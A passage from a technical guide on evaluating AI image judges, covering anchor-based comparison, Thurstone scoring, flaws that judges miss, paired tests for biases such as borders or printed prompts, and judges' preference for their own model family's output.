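If the judge's probabilities are available, a team can average them across the two orders before choosing a winner. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% chance in one order and 45% in the other. Two separate verdicts would conflict, but the average is 67.5%, so A wins. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, combining the probabilities before choosing a winner raised accuracy on one set of text answers from 56.7% to 73.1%. Part of the gain probably came from fewer ties, which the judges were allowed to declare.

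Judges that choose among more than two outputs can have a similar bias. *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark that compares the visual results of computer-vision methods, found that a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, favoured the last option. Training it on every rotation of the options reduced this bias and raised its accuracy by 10.6 points. A team whose judge hasn't been trained this way can rotate the options in its prompts and average the results.

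### Compare2Score: from comparisons to a single score

An anchor image lets a team use comparisons without comparing every pair. With five anchors, 100 new images need 500 comparisons in one order, compared with 4,950 for all possible pairs. *Adaptive Image Quality Assessment via Teaching Large Multimodal Model to Compare* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, called Compare2Score, for grading photographs:

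1. **Train the judge to compare.** The researchers trained mPLUG-Owl2, an open model, on 180,000 pairs of images with human ratings. For each pair, it learned to call the second image inferior, worse, similar, better or superior. Both images always came from the same dataset, since rating standards differ between datasets.
2. **Choose the anchors.** The method divides a set of rated photographs into five quality ranges and takes one image from each. It picks the image on which human raters agreed most.
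3. **Compare the new image with each anchor.** The method calculates an expected score from the probabilities of the five words, with values from 0 for "inferior" to 1 for "superior". It treats the result as the new image's chance of beating the anchor.
4. **Convert the results to one score.** The method adds the results of comparing the anchors with one another, then finds the quality scores that best fit all the probabilities.

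The last step uses a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927:

P(i beats j) = Φ(qᵢ − qⱼ)

where qᵢ and qⱼ are the quality scores and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose three anchors have scores of −1, 0 and 1, and a new image beats them with probabilities of 0.93, 0.69 and 0.31. A score of 0.5 fits all three, since Φ(1.5) = 0.93, Φ(0.5) = 0.69 and Φ(−0.5) = 0.31. These scores have no fixed unit, so a team that wants grades from 1 to 5 has to convert them with the help of human-rated images.

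The source of the anchors made little difference. The researchers took anchors from a set of ordinary photographs, a set of artificially distorted ones and AGIQA-3K, a set of AI-generated images. They then tested each group of anchors on six sets of photographs. The correlation with human ratings changed by no more than 0.013 on any set. Using more than one anchor from each quality range didn't help and made grading slower.

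Choosing the anchors carefully mattered more. Picking them at random lowered the Spearman correlation on all six sets, by 0.008 to 0.038. Random picks may leave gaps in the quality range or include images that people disagree about, but the test doesn't separate these causes.

The evidence for generated images is weaker. On AGIQA-3K, which was not in the training data, Compare2Score had a Spearman correlation of 0.730 with human ratings, compared with 0.725 for Q-Align, which gives scores directly. The method also depends on a judge that can compare images well. Using probabilities instead of counting wins improved results for all five untrained or differently trained models in the study, but the four general-purpose ones still had correlations below 0.6. Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, so newer ones may do better.

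Compare2Score also assumes that reversing the order of a pair would give the complementary probability. A team that uses an ordinary prompted judge should check this by presenting each pair in both orders.

### MobileForge: hiding the original among the candidates

An anchor can also test whether the judge's rankings are reliable. *Looks Right, Works Right* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) uses one this way in MobileForge, a benchmark in which models rebuild mobile apps from screenshots. The judge sees a screen's original design and ranks six models' versions, along with an unlabeled copy of the original, by how closely they match it. The copy should rank first because it is identical to the reference. If it doesn't, the benchmark discards the ranking and runs the judge again.

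A judge that ranked the seven candidates at random would pass this check one time in seven. Each valid ranking contributes to a Borda score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with each rival a model beats. The judge ranks each set three times, with the candidates shown in different orders, to reduce position bias.

Wu and colleagues chose list-wise ranking after a small test with three screens and five models. Pairwise comparison took 60 calls and had a position bias of 23.3%. That is 7 of 30 pairs, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 12% and 41%. List-wise ranking took nine calls but was also affected by order, since rankings from different shuffles had a Kendall correlation of 0.82 with one another.

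To choose a judge, Wu and colleagues ran the check on 33 screens. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the original first almost every time, but GPT-5.1 did so in only about 35% of calls. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.1 often identified the original, labeled it "not an independent candidate" and ranked it last.

GPT-5.1's failures may therefore not be perceptual, since it had to recognize the original to rank it last for that reason. It seems to have read the task as ranking the attempts to copy the design, which is reasonable. Wu and colleagues excluded it because it didn't follow the instruction literally, and they don't claim that it judges images badly. A fairer test would tell the judge that one candidate may be identical to the reference and should be ranked like any other.

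Passing the check also doesn't prove much about harder decisions, because spotting an identical copy is easier than ranking two flawed versions. A team could add a test of whether the judge ranks a copy with one small fault below the original.

Agreement with people is better evidence. On 55 screens, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.716 with human rankings, and it picked the same best version as people did 83.6% of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated the evaluation on 139 screens, its overall ranking of the six models differed only in the order of one adjacent pair.

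The results also show why a ranking needs a separate measure of quality. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Borda score of 0.91 and came first on 26 of the 29 apps, but it averaged only 2.99 out of 5 when the judge scored each version separately.

### Two judges for 3D meshes

A 3D object looks different from every side, so a fair comparison has to show the judge the same views of each object. *A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, June 2026) describes a way to do this for meshes, 3D surfaces made of small flat faces, that a model generates from a single photograph. The protocol scales each mesh to the same size and renders it from 24 fixed angles. Two judges from different developers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, then compare meshes made from the same photograph. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and the protocol keeps only verdicts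 that don't change with the order.

About 26% of verdicts changed. The two judges agreed on 83% of the 120 pairs for which both gave a consistent verdict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66. Agreement was 95% to 97% on the clearest contrasts but 72% on a group of more ambiguous pairs. These figures probably overstate agreement on an ordinary sample because the protocol discards inconsistent verdicts.

Asaria and colleagues did not compare the judges with people, so the test doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Two judges can make the same mistakes, and these two are not fully independent because InternVL3-8B uses a language model from the Qwen2.5 family. When the researchers removed faces from meshes made by the generator Stable Fast 3D, the judge preferred the intact mesh only 40% of the time, which is not clearly different from guessing. The damage was barely visible in the small renders,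 so larger images might help more than a second judge.

### How the anchor affects resolution

An anchor separates outputs best when its quality is close to theirs. In Thurstone's model, increasing an image's score from 0 to 0.25 raises its chance of beating an anchor at 0 from 50% to 60%. The same increase from 2.25 to 2.5 raises that chance only from 98.8% to 99.4%. MobileForge's perfect original would be useless as the only anchor in pairwise comparisons, because every candidate should lose to it.

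Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured this effect on text. They took 22 language models and 750 prompts, and in turn used each model's answers as the anchor for ranking all the models. They compared each ranking with the ranking from comparing every pair of models directly. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Kendall correlation was 0.957 when the anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest. The weakest models also made poor anchors.

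A prompt separates two models only if their results against the anchor differ. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts did not help rank the others. On average, a prompt separated two models 45% of the time with o3 as the anchor and 61% of the time with o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure.

The choice of anchor affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. To detect that one model beats another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, a team needs about 617 such prompts. That takes about 1,370 prompts in total with o3 as the anchor and 1,010 with o3 Mini. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that the choice of anchor affected agreement with human rankings at least as much as the choice among their five judges.

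Adding more prompts can't fix every problem with a single anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite 2025 research by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, who found that text judges' preferences can be circular, so a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Two anchors can then produce different rankings. Using several anchors reduces this risk.

No comparable study appears to exist for generated images, but the number of comparisons needed is the same. A team with three or fewer generators can compare every pair and needs no anchor. A team with more can first test a few possible anchors on a small sample. In the text study, ten prompts were enough to identify the worst anchors. For a filter with a pass mark, the most useful anchor is an image that only just passes.

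Another option is to change the anchor during grading. *WeGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, keeps a library of anchor images sorted by category. The judge compares a generated image side by side with an anchor and rates it as below, equal to or above the anchor's level. The system uses the results so far to pick the next anchor, so later anchors should be closer to the image's quality.

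Anchors also go out of date. As generators improve, their outputs start to beat every anchor, and the comparisons no longer show which generator is better. A team that adds stronger anchors should first compare them with the old ones, so it can place old and new results on the same scale.

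## What people see in generated images that judges miss

A judge model can't lower an image's score for a sixth finger it doesn't detect, however good its rating scale or anchor images are. An overall correlation with human ratings can hide such failures because it combines qualities the judge detects well with ones it detects poorly.

### Six qualities rated separately

Parthasarathy and colleagues collected ratings that explain the overall figures. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images that the team had made with open generators. One person rated each pair on overall preference and on six separate qualities. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models then rated the same pairs. The table shows Pearson correlations between the models' ratings and the human ratings.

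| Quality | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of the requested objects | 0.501 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Composition (number and position) | 0.467 | 0.397 | 0.339 |
| Anatomy and object shape | 0.398 | 0.390 | 0.337 |
| Aesthetics | 0.376 | 0.338 | 0.260 |
| Artifacts | 0.349 | 0.361 | 0.307 |
| Style and color | 0.337 | 0.336 | 0.282 |
| Overall preference | 0.461 | 0.407 | 0.362 |

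All three models were best at judging whether the requested objects were present. This was the only one of the six qualities not strongly linked to people's overall preferences, but it was closely tied to Claude's.

People's ratings of composition and requested objects were strongly linked. Their ratings of aesthetics and style were more weakly linked, as were those of anatomy and artifacts. GPT-4o's ratings of the six qualities were almost unrelated to one another, though its overall preference still followed aesthetics.

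Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that models don't relate the qualities to one another as people do. The method may explain some of this difference. Each person gave all seven ratings on one screen, so liking an image could have raised all its ratings, while the models answered a separate prompt for each quality. Random errors in the models' ratings would also weaken the correlations between their ratings of different qualities. A judge that scores each criterion independently may be useful, since a rubric with sub-scores is meant to work that way.

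Disagreement among people explains little of the gap in the table. On part of the set, college students' ratings correlated with the researchers' ratings at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on which quality was being rated.

### Impossible bodies

Parthasarathy and colleagues also built image sets that each test one quality. For anatomy, they rendered 50,000 images of a 3D human body, half of them with joint positions outside the normal range, and asked whether the body was anatomically correct. For composition, they showed two household objects and asked whether their positions matched the prompt. For style, they used six styles and asked whether the image's style matched the prompt. For aesthetics, they took the "correct" score from another model, AesExpert.

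| Grader | Anatomy | Composition | Style | Aesthetics (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2% | 99% | 79% | 0.671 |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% | 61.8% | 0.583 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.8% | 57.4% | 62.7% | 0.037 |
| Best model trained for the task | 57.6% | 91.2% | 81.8% | 0.847 |

The best general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 52.0% on anatomy, where guessing gives 50%. The models often labeled energetic but possible poses, such as a soccer kick or a runner seen from below, as impossible. Parthasarathy and colleagues then prompted the models to write down the joint angles before answering. The angles were reasonable, but accuracy was 46% for GPT and Gemini and 54% for Claude. The models could apparently estimate roughly how the limbs were bent but not judge whether a body can bend that way.

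People scored 78%, so some of these images were hard for them too. Plain renderings of a body are also quite different from a generated photograph with a fused hand.

*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), a later study of medical images, found that models answered "five" in 74% of cases where a hand had more than five fingers. Mentioning in the prompt that rare variants were possible helped only modestly. The models seem to rely on what hands usually look like. A judge may do the same with a generated hand, which would be another reason it misses an extra finger in plain view.

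### Deliberate flaws and the judging format

Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tested newer judges on a wider range of flaws. Gemini 3 Pro Image generated images for 750 prompts and then edited them to introduce a flaw. People reviewed the results and kept 1,844 flawed images, leaving out flaws that were too obvious. The flaws fall into four groups:

- wrong objects, colors, positions or sizes
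- incomplete or inconsistent scenes, such as realistic people in a cartoon setting
- impossible physics or causes, such as a shadow that points towards the light
- errors in text and symbols, such as "COEFEE" on a shop sign

The table shows how often each judge missed the flaw.

| Judging format | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, short prompt | 46.2% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
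| One image, general rubric | 46.2% | 52.3% | 56.3% | 54.2% |
| One image, separate criteria | 33.0% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 46.5% |
| Two images, short prompt | 31.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% | 32.8% |
| Two images, separate criteria | 17.7% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.9% |
| One image with the original as a reference | 21.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 27.8% |

All four judges had their lowest miss rates when comparing two images on separate criteria. But the rates aren't strictly comparable across formats, because each format defines a "miss" differently. With one image, a miss means the judge gave the flawed image the same score as the original. With two images, it means the judge didn't choose the original, and with a reference, it means the judge gave the flawed image full marks.

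The results for single images also look better than they are, because any change in the score counts as noticing the flaw, even an increase. Khan and colleagues included 519 harmless edits, which shouldn't affect the score. With the short prompt, Gemini changed its score for 54% of the flawed images and 45% of the harmless edits. With separate criteria, it did so for 67% and 57%. Separate criteria gave the score more chances to change, but the rate rose almost as much for harmless edits (12 points) as for flaws (13 points). Comparisons have a similar problem, since Gemini with separate criteria called the two images equally good in only 14% of the harmless cases.

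When scoring or comparing images, judges had the most trouble with violations of physics and causality, and the least with inconsistent scenes. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. On single images, medium reasoning effort worked better than high.

The study has no human miss rate to compare with these figures. The reviewers saw both images side by side, with a description of the flaw. People who scored the flawed image on its own might have missed some of these flaws too.

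### Small edits that go unnoticed

A model judging edited images can miss the edit. VIEScore (Ku et al.) gives examples from GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaVA in which an editor successfully changed a small patch of a picture and people saw the change, but the judge treated the two images as identical. The paper suggests that the models attend to the overall content and overlook details of color and texture, but it doesn't count how often this happened. On text-guided editing, GPT-4v's scores for semantic consistency had a correlation of only 0.26 with human ratings. GPT-4o sometimes missed edits too, but its correlation was 0.41, close to the 0.42 between people.

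The best 2026 models rarely mistake a changed image for an identical one when the change is listed among the answer choices. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested models on 1,543 pairs of similar images. Each question offered a true difference, two false ones and "no difference", which was always wrong. The last column of the table covers changes in noise, texture, lighting and overall color.

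| Model | Chose "no difference" | Correct on all questions | Correct on noise, texture, lighting and overall color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6% | 89.6% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 84.4% | 85.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 21.8% | 67.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 24.8% | 58.0% | 33.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36.8% | 48.9% | 16.0% |

Small open models still often miss changes that people see, and teams use models of this size as judges. On texture changes, most of which were smoothed faces, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 87.6% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 8.5%. A judge like Qwen3-VL-8B could miss that an image editor regularly smooths skin.

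A real judge has a harder task because it gets no list of possible changes. The wording of the options also made some answers easier to guess. A rule based only on their capitalization and punctuation got 38.2% right overall, and 61.2% on objects that had appeared or disappeared. Instead of offering options, *DiffSpot* (2026) had 13 models list the differences between two versions of a web page. The best model found 40.7% of the changes, and every model found less than 23% of the hardest ones.

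*DiffSpot* used web pages rather than photographs, so its result may not fully apply to photo edits. It is most relevant to the criterion that the rest of the picture should stay the same, because a judge of edits is told which change the user asked for but gets no hint about unrequested changes.

### Why a flaw doesn't lower the score

A judge may overlook a flaw in its rating because it doesn't detect the flaw, or because it detects the flaw but doesn't count it. People may also disagree about whether a flaw matters, so the first two causes are easiest to separate on flaws that people agree about. For *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 475 generated images with one obvious flaw, such as a mangled hand, and 475 images without it, including 356 real photographs. They asked separately whether there was a flaw, which part of the picture it was in, which box contained it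 and which description fitted it.

| Grader | Flaws detected | Real photographs correctly called free of flaws | All four answers right on flawed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 96.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% | 1.9% |

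Some models could identify flaws that they didn't report. Qwen3.5 answered all three follow-up questions correctly on 27.8% of the flawed images, but it also answered "yes" to the first question, whether there was a flaw, on only 12.6%. So on about 15% of the images, it picked out the right flaw but answered "no" when asked whether there was one. Guessing would get all three follow-up questions right less than 1% of the time.

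Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged nearly every flawed image, but it often got the flaw's location or description wrong, and it also flagged half of the real photographs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images have an obvious flaw and the false alarm rates are the same as on the photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro would flag all 50 flawed images and about 470 good ones. Flash Lite would flag 42 flawed images and about 64 good ones, so the cheaper model is a better filter for most purposes.

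Questions that suggest a flaw can also lead a model to report one that isn't there. For 119 of the flawed images, the set includes the original generated picture from before the researchers added the flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not answer "none of these" to all three follow-up questions for any of these originals. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to choose a description of the flaw with no image attached, it chose one 68% of the time instead of answering that the image was missing.

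Khan and colleagues looked for flaws that the Gemini judge had detected but not reflected in its scores. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the judge's explanations mentioned an error. Some did even though the score hadn't changed, mostly when the judge scored one image at a time. Counting those cases as successes improved the results only slightly, so most of the missed flaws weren't mentioned in the explanations. This suggests the judge didn't detect them, though it could also have detected a flaw and left it out.

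Disagreement among people matters more for general quality than for obvious flaws. VIEScore reports that its raters agreed less on perceptual quality than on semantic consistency, and mentions eyesight, screen resolution and leniency as possible reasons. A low correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings of perceptual quality is therefore weak evidence that the judge can't detect flaws.

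To find out why a judge misses flaws, a team can collect images that it scored too high and have several people score them without being told what is wrong. If they agree that an image is poor, the team can ask the judge about the flawed area, with "no flaw" as an option, and ask the same question about a clean image. If the judge answers both correctly, a rubric that specifies how much to deduct may solve the problem. If it gets either one wrong, the team probably needs a closer crop or a different judge.

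### Help from specialist models

Specialist models built to measure details could supply the ones a judge overlooks. *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists* (Do, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) adds the output of such models to the judge's prompt. One detects objects, one describes aesthetics, one estimates how much of the image has artifacts, and one scores technical quality. For edited images, two more compare the faces and the overall look with the source. The table shows the judge's agreement with people, first without specialists and then with all those that apply to the task. Agreement is measured as accuracy for pairs and Pearson correlation for single images.

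| Judge | Pairs of edited photographs | Pairs of generated images | Single images (ImageReward) | Single images (AIGIQA-30K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4% → 66.7% | 57.7% → 58.0% | 0.318 → 0.394 | 0.723 → 0.805 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% → 74.6% | 61.8% → 60.8% | 0.315 → 0.345 | 0.643 → 0.658 |

The specialists helped with single images, especially for GPT-4o, but on pairs they made little difference or did harm. The changes on edited photographs could be due to chance, as there were only 444 pairs. Do and colleagues think pairs need specialists that compare two images directly.

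Adding more specialists can also make a judgment worse. In one example, GPT-4o chose the wrong edit of a portrait because it overlooked which version had kept the person's face. It chose correctly with the face-comparison model, but chose wrongly again when the researchers added more specialists.

Much of the gain on single images probably came from the quality scorer, Q-SiT, which was the most useful specialist for both judges. Q-SiT alone had a correlation of 0.753 on AIGIQA-30K, and GPT-4o with all the specialists did better than either Q-SiT or GPT-4o alone. The average of two imperfect graders often beats both, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4o detected more in the image. The study doesn't report how well a plain average of Q-SiT's score and GPT-4o's independent score would do, which would help test this.

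Models built to detect artifacts are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested three on obvious flaws in images, asking which of four boxes contained the flaw. The best, LEGION, was right on fewer than half of the images. PAL4VST, which Do and colleagues used, scored close to chance.

Training the judge to use the specialists worked better than adding their output to the prompt. On AIGIQA-30K, the small model InternVL3-8B had a correlation of 0.724 on its own, 0.774 with the specialists' output, and 0.853 after being trained to use it. The training data included other images from the same collection, so the gain may be smaller on new kinds of images. On edited photographs, the trained model reached 58.6%, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro without any help.

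### Training on altered images

Another remedy is to train the judge on images with known faults. Parthasarathy and colleagues trained LLaVA, an open model, on their artificial sets, and its accuracy rose from 52.0% to 91.2% on composition and from 57.2% to 81.8% on style.

Results on anatomy barely improved. The best result, 57.6%, came from a model trained only on general data about images and the differences between them, with none of the anatomy images. The best model trained on the anatomy images scored 55.4%. Both scores were the highest of many training runs, so luck may have raised them.

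The new skills, such as telling left from right in artificial pictures, also didn't carry over to judging real output. On the original pairs of generated images, no trained model had a Cohen's kappa above 0.043 with people's overall preferences, compared with 0.176 for GPT-4o.

*Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to detect and locate AI edits in photographs, with competitive results. More data might improve the model, but each training image needs a label and a map of the edited area, and public datasets contain few such images. A team that edits its own images can record both while editing. The team should then test the trained judge on flaws that generators produced by accident, since the judge has to catch those in practice.

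## Features that change a score without changing quality

Here, a bias is a change in score caused by something the rubric doesn't cover, such as a black border around the picture. Missing a flaw is a different kind of error. Whether a feature causes bias depends on the rubric. Brightness may deserve points under "lighting" but not under "matches the prompt".

### The paired test

Comparing the scores of bright and dark images doesn't reveal a bias, because the images may differ in other ways. A paired test gives the judge the same image with and without the feature and averages the differences:

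average change = Σ (score with the feature − score without it) / number of images

If 200 images gain 0.15 points on average and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is 0.8 / √200, or about 0.06. The 95% interval is then about 0.04 to 0.26, so the bias is probably real but small.

A team should also score the unaltered images twice to see how much the scores change by chance. It should calculate the average size of the score changes, ignoring their sign, because increases and decreases cancel out in an ordinary average. A few people should check that the altered images are as good as the originals, since extra brightness can wash out detail.

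### Brightness, borders, boxes and text

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, ran paired tests on FRAME, a benchmark of 500 DALL-E 3 images, with 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. To get both good and bad matches between image and prompt, the researchers changed details of some prompts before generating the images, then had people rate each image against the original prompt.

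Eight judges scored the images from 0 to 5, then scored versions with changes such as more brightness, a black border, boxes drawn around objects, or visible text. The table shows average scores for indoor scenes, which were among the most affected.

| Judge | Original | Brightness | Black border | Boxes | Prompt printed on the image | "Reference Image" printed on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
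| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 2.01 | 1.89 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.05 | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 2.95 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.92 | 3.17 | 2.95 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 2.30 | 1.51 |

Boxes had the largest effect on GPT-4o, raising its average from 1.14 to 2.05. They also raised GPT-4.1's scores for pictures of people by 14.9%, from 1.65 to 1.90, but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's scores for illustrations by 8%. The words "Reference Image" lowered GPT-4o's average in all five domains. Many other changes had almost no effect. For example, GPT-4.1 gave outdoor scenes an average of 2.81 with or without extra brightness. Many of the averages are low, so percentages can make small effects look large. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's 11.1% increase for brighter pictures of animals is a rise from 1.02 to 1.13.

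Printing the prompt on the image was the only change that raised the average score for every judge in every domain. GPT-4.1's average rose by between 4% and 7%. This bias could affect ordinary grading, since some generators write words from the prompt into the picture without being asked.

Small score increases from changes to brightness, borders and text prove little, because the researchers tried several versions of each change and reported the one with the largest effect for each judge and domain. If brightness had no effect and average scores varied only by chance, the highest average among the 16 brightness levels they tried would still beat the original's about 94% of the time. The boxes don't have this problem because the researchers tried only one version.

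A higher score can also be more accurate. People gave the indoor scenes an average of 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 1.85 when rescaled to 0 to 5, so GPT-4o's average was closer to the human average with the boxes than without them. The boxes may have helped it find objects it had overlooked. Hwang and colleagues do not report how well the judges' scores correlate with human scores, so it is unclear whether the judges became worse at ranking images.

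Warning the judge hardly helped. The researchers told GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes that don't affect how well the image matches the prompt. Black borders raised its scores by 0.14 points (10.4%) without the warning and 0.13 points (10.1%) with it. When it reasoned before scoring, the increase was also 0.13 points, but this was only 7.4% because its scores were higher to begin with. The researchers had picked the border widths using the original grading prompt, so the similar results with the other two grading prompts suggest that the border effect is real. Cropping plain borders before grading would be more reliable than a warning.

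Pairwise comparison didn't remove the problem either. Hwang and colleagues generated a second set of images from the same prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the two sets, showing it each pair in both orders. In four of the five domains, the first set won no more often than the second. After the researchers printed the prompts on the first set's images, that set won more often in all four.

### Missing and mismatched inputs

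A judge can also fail to change its score when it should. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models for both kinds of error. The models graded written answers to questions about images on a scale from 1 to 10. They did not grade generated images. The benchmark has 1,804 items and changes the question, the image or both in nine ways. Five of the changes should lower the score, and the other four should not affect it.

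The two measures compare the original score, y, with the score after the change, ŷ:

Bias-Deviation = max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

Bias-Conformity = 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

Bias-Deviation measures how much of the possible fall in score took place after a change that should lower it. Bias-Conformity measures how stable the score was after a change that shouldn't matter. The best value for both is 1. If an answer's score falls from 9 to 7, its Bias-Deviation is 2/8, or 0.25, and its Bias-Conformity is 0.75. The table shows the averages across the judges.

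| Change | The score should | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black image in place of the real one | fall | 0.287 |
| Question removed | fall | 0.317 |
| Black image and question removed | fall | 0.547 |
| Unrelated question | fall | 0.976 |
| Unrelated image | fall | 0.516 |
| Caption of the image added to the question | stay the same | 0.856 |
| Unrelated image added to a text-only question | stay the same | 0.905 |
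| Image altered without changing its meaning | stay the same | 0.835 |
| Words from the question printed on the image | stay the same | 0.874 |

Judges almost always detected when an answer didn't fit the question, but many gave high scores to answers they couldn't check. With a black image, GPT-5.1 had a Bias-Deviation of only 0.192, so an answer that had scored 9 would still get about 7.5. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.912, and Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on reached 0.680. The results for missing questions are harder to interpret, because an answer can describe the image correctly even if the judge can't see the question.

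The stability results probably overstate the bias, because scores also varied between repeated runs on the same input. The average variance was 0.8, so two scores for the same input typically differed by about a point. A one-point change in an answer that scored 9 gives a Bias-Conformity of 0.875, close to the averages in the table. But chance doesn't explain all of the bias, because LLaVA-Critic-7B's scores didn't vary between runs and its Bias-Conformity for altered images was still only 0.869.

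Better prompts helped somewhat. When Lee and colleagues told judges to check the question, image and answer one by one before scoring, the average over all nine changes rose from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, but stayed almost the same for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

These results don't show how the same models would score generated images, but a team can easily run similar checks by giving its judge a black image, an image made for a different prompt, or an edited photograph with the wrong source image. If the scores stay high, the judge isn't using the pictures properly. The black image also shows what scores to expect if a software error keeps images from loading.

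### A judge's own model family

Benchmarks often use a model from Google or OpenAI to grade images from both companies' generators, so a judge that favoured its own company's images would distort the ranking. The most thorough study of this problem, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), concerns captions. Twelve models captioned 4,500 photographs and scored one another's captions, producing about 1.3 million scores.

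A model may score its own captions highly because they are good. To separate quality from preference, the researchers put all the judges' average scores on the same scale, so that generous and harsh judges were comparable, and then compared the scores different judges gave each model's captions. All 12 models rated their own captions higher than the average judge did. Some models also favoured others in the same family. Koyama and colleagues suggest that judges prefer text they would have been likely to write themselves. This explanation applies less clearly to generated images, which often come from a separate model.

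The available evidence on generated images comes from benchmarks in which two judges scored the same outputs. The table shows six generators' scores out of 100 in *MDMR-Bench*.

| Generator | Company | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | OpenAI | 88.8 | 86.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 77.5 | 75.2 | 2.3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 85.1 | 81.2 | 3.9 |
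| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 81.2 | 78.4 | 2.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 | ByteDance | 78.8 | 74.7 | 4.1 |
| Seedream 4.0 | ByteDance | 77.8 | 75.5 | 2.3 |

Gemini scored every generator higher than GPT-5.4 did, by an average of 3.4 points for Google's generators and 2.4 for OpenAI's. The difference of about one point could reflect the two judges' combined preference for their own companies' generators, but it is smaller than the gap between the two Seedream models. However, Gemini wrote the checklist that both judges used, so any preference built into the questions would affect both judges' scores.

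*VIF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether generators follow visual instructions such as boxes and arrows, had a similar result. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both rated OpenAI's generators above Google's at following these instructions. Qwen3-VL-32B, which belongs to neither company, did the same, and it ranked the generators in nearly the same order as the average of the other two judges.

Differences in strictness between graders can hide a grader's preference for its own model family, or look like one. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded scientific diagrams from several systems, one of which used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to draw them. Gemini ranked that system first, with a score of 56.5, while GPT-6 Astra ranked it last, with 18.3. The diagrams often had small errors, such as arrows that didn't connect to anything, which GPT-6 Astra penalized heavily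 and Gemini overlooked.

*EduIllustrate* (2026), a study of illustrated teaching material, gives the clearest sign that models favor their own output. Gemini 3 Pro gave its own material 88.8%, while GPT-5 gave the same material 79.6%. GPT-5 gave its own material 81.8%, about 21 points more than Gemini did. The two judges differed by only 2.4 points on material from Kimi K2.5, so a difference in overall strictness doesn't explain the gaps. But the material combines text and pictures, so the judges may have preferred their own writing rather than their own pictures.

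No published study appears to have isolated family preference on generated images. Researchers would need human scores and judges from two companies to check whether each judge's signed bias is higher for images from its own company's generators. Until such a study exists, a team whose judge comes from the same company as one of the generators it ranks should repeat the ranking with a judge from another company.

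### Faces, race and culture

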